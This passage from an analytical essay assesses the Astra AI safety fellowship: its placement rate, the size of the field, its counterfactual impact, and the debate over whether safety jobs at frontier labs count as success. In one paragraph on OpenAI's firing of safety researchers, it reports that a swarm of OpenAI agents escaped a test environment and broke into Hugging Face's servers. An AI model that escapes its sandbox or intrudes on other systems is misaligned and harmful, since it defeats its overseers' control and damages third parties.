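Anthropic's 35% is lower than these numbers, but it covers only fellows who joined Anthropic itself. The company says it has helped "many more" to work on safety elsewhere, but gives no number. The equivalent for Astra would be the share of fellows whose hosts hired them. Three are confirmed (Michael Chen, Aryan Bhatt and Jan Betley), which would be 15% of a cohort of 20. The true share may well be higher, because at least seven placements are still unknown.

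When Constellation announced Astra in 2023, it wrote that over 15 participants in its earlier programs, including a machine learning bootcamp, were working on AI safety at seven organizations, but it did not say how many people had taken part. Constellation's later claim about Astra is more informative because it at least gives a percentage.

### Seventeen people in a field of about 1,100

The newest estimate of the field's size is from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, of whom 600 do technical research and 500 do other work such as policy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. Seventeen Astra fellows would be about 1.5% of the 2025 workforce. Even if all 17 were new to the field, they would account for only 2.4% of its growth since 2022.

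The estimate is rough because its author guessed what share of each organization's staff worked on AI safety. In a discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author conceded that some guesses may have been too high, while a commenter thought the total was probably far too low. The MATS figures suggest that the commenter was right. 80% of its 446 fellows is about 357 people, nearly a third of the estimated field, and it would be surprising if one program, even a large one, had trained that much of the workforce. If the field is twice as big as estimated, Astra's first cohort makes up less than 1% of it.

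A head count can understate what a small program achieves, though. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood Research, and Chen advises the officials who would handle an AI emergency in California. If either of them would not have got their current job without Astra, that could matter more than several ordinary placements.

### What would have happened without Astra

The program's counterfactual effect is the number of fellows who went into AI safety minus the number who would have done so anyway. The placement rate alone doesn't measure this. Suppose 17 of 20 fellows, or 85%, have jobs in the field. The program added two people if 15 of them would have found such jobs without Astra, but 12 if only five would have.

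Chen's statement that Astra "directly led" to his job at METR is the best evidence of a large effect. It would also have been hard for him to get the same experience elsewhere. A commenter on Constellation's 2023 announcement noted that Astra, unlike that winter's MATS program, was working with METR. Lifland and Dean could not have worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through MATS either.

The long trial period could also change who gets hired, because a host can discover a good researcher whose résumé would not have led to an interview. This should matter most for people from other fields, such as Felix Binder, who came from cognitive science.

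Other fellows had closer substitutes for Astra. The same commenter listed four researchers who were mentoring in both Astra and MATS that winter: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. Six of the ten Astra fellows with known placements worked under one of the four. If Constellation had turned them down, some might have worked with the same mentor through MATS, which usually took 50 to 60 people at a time. For those fellows, Astra's contribution may have been an office at Constellation and a different set of colleagues.

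Selection is an even bigger problem for the claim that Astra had a large effect. Constellation and the hosts choose fellows much as an employer would, so they are likely to pick people whom employers would hire anyway. Patrick Leask of the second cohort, for example, co-wrote papers for two leading machine learning conferences in 2025, before joining Astra. If Leask gets a research job, it will be difficult to tell how much a few months at Constellation helped.

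Leask and Caleb Biddulph, another fellow in the second cohort, had also been through MATS. If they go on to work in AI safety, both programs can include them in their placement figures. This doesn't affect the 80%, which covers the first cohort, but Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in that cohort, had also trained in MATS. Both programs may well have helped Treutlein, but a funder adding up their results could count the same researcher twice.

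The program can also help a fellow get hired without adding a person to the field. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents told MATS that the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills make someone more useful in any job, but a better résumé or reference may only move a candidate ahead of someone else for the same opening. The field then gains only the difference in ability between the two candidates, which could still be large if employers struggle to identify the better one.

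The most useful test would be to compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected in the last round. If 85% of fellows and 60% of those applicants were working in AI safety two years later, the 25-point gap would be a reasonable first estimate of Astra's effect. If both figures were 85%, the program would have done little to bring people into the field, though it might have helped them get there sooner or find better jobs.

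One cohort would be too small. With 20 people in each group, a gap of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the result would be compatible with no effect. Constellation would need to combine several cohorts and trace both groups in the same way, perhaps through public profiles, since rejected applicants are less likely to fill in a survey.

Applicants who narrowly miss out also keep applying to programs. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program had applied before. Some of the people Astra rejected will have joined MATS or another fellowship, or got into Astra later. Comparing near misses with fellows would then show what Astra adds beyond the next-best option, which is probably the more useful number for a funder choosing between programs.

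### Whether a job at a frontier lab is a success

Constellation counts safety jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as good outcomes. That has become much more controversial in the past few months. In his October 8 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on researchers who put safety first to quit. Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that one company or country has to win the race because the others would be worse, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

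Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources insiders have. He is also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and writes that groups like it lack time and people.

Joe Benton, one of Astra's listed mentors, had already left Anthropic for METR, and explained why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton believes that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that the public could fail to notice if a company lost control of its systems. Independent assessments could change both the companies' incentives and what outsiders know. Benton published the post days after Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. But not everyone who agreed with the warning resigned. Nolan (2026) reported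 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view of the danger.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has made the best-known recent case for staying. He opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness." *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his argument before attacking it. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, a good outcome will depend largely on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously, and they are less likely to if everyone who cares about it has quit. In a later reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander adds that his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to agree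 on a pause among themselves, which would also be easier with sympathetic people inside.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but still expects that reasonable calls to quit will do more good than harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's fallback plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race to win, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before anyone else can.

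Neither side's general argument fully addresses the fact that some safety work is difficult to do outside an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Binder studies the character of models at Meta. Only people inside a company can make its choices about a model's character, although outsiders can criticize them.

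A few years at a lab may also make someone more useful afterwards. Benton's move, for example, gives METR someone who knows a frontier lab from the inside. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a list by someone who was about to join a lab's safety team, points out that people respect the opinions of former employees and that one OpenAI whistleblower had testified before a Senate committee. The list also warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputation of everyone who worked at these companies.

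Both sides gained new evidence the day after Bengio's letter, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who are both on Astra's mentor list. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

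If the researchers are right, inside access is worth less than its defenders think, because a company can withdraw it as soon as someone uses it inconveniently. But METR could investigate only because people at OpenAI were willing to talk to it, which is a reason to want safety-minded staff there. OpenAI has not been specific enough about what the three did for outsiders to judge the dismissals. Benton has also left, so none of the three frontier-lab mentors on Astra's list still works at the company Constellation names.

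The dispute could change the placement rate far more than any rounding. Suppose again that 17 of 20 fellows have jobs in the field. Of the ten whose jobs are known, only Treutlein and Binder work at AI companies. Constellation also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as employers, so each should employ at least one of the remaining seven. Someone who agrees with Bengio and leaves out every job at an AI company would get a rate of 45% if the other four all work at AI companies, and 65% if none of them do.
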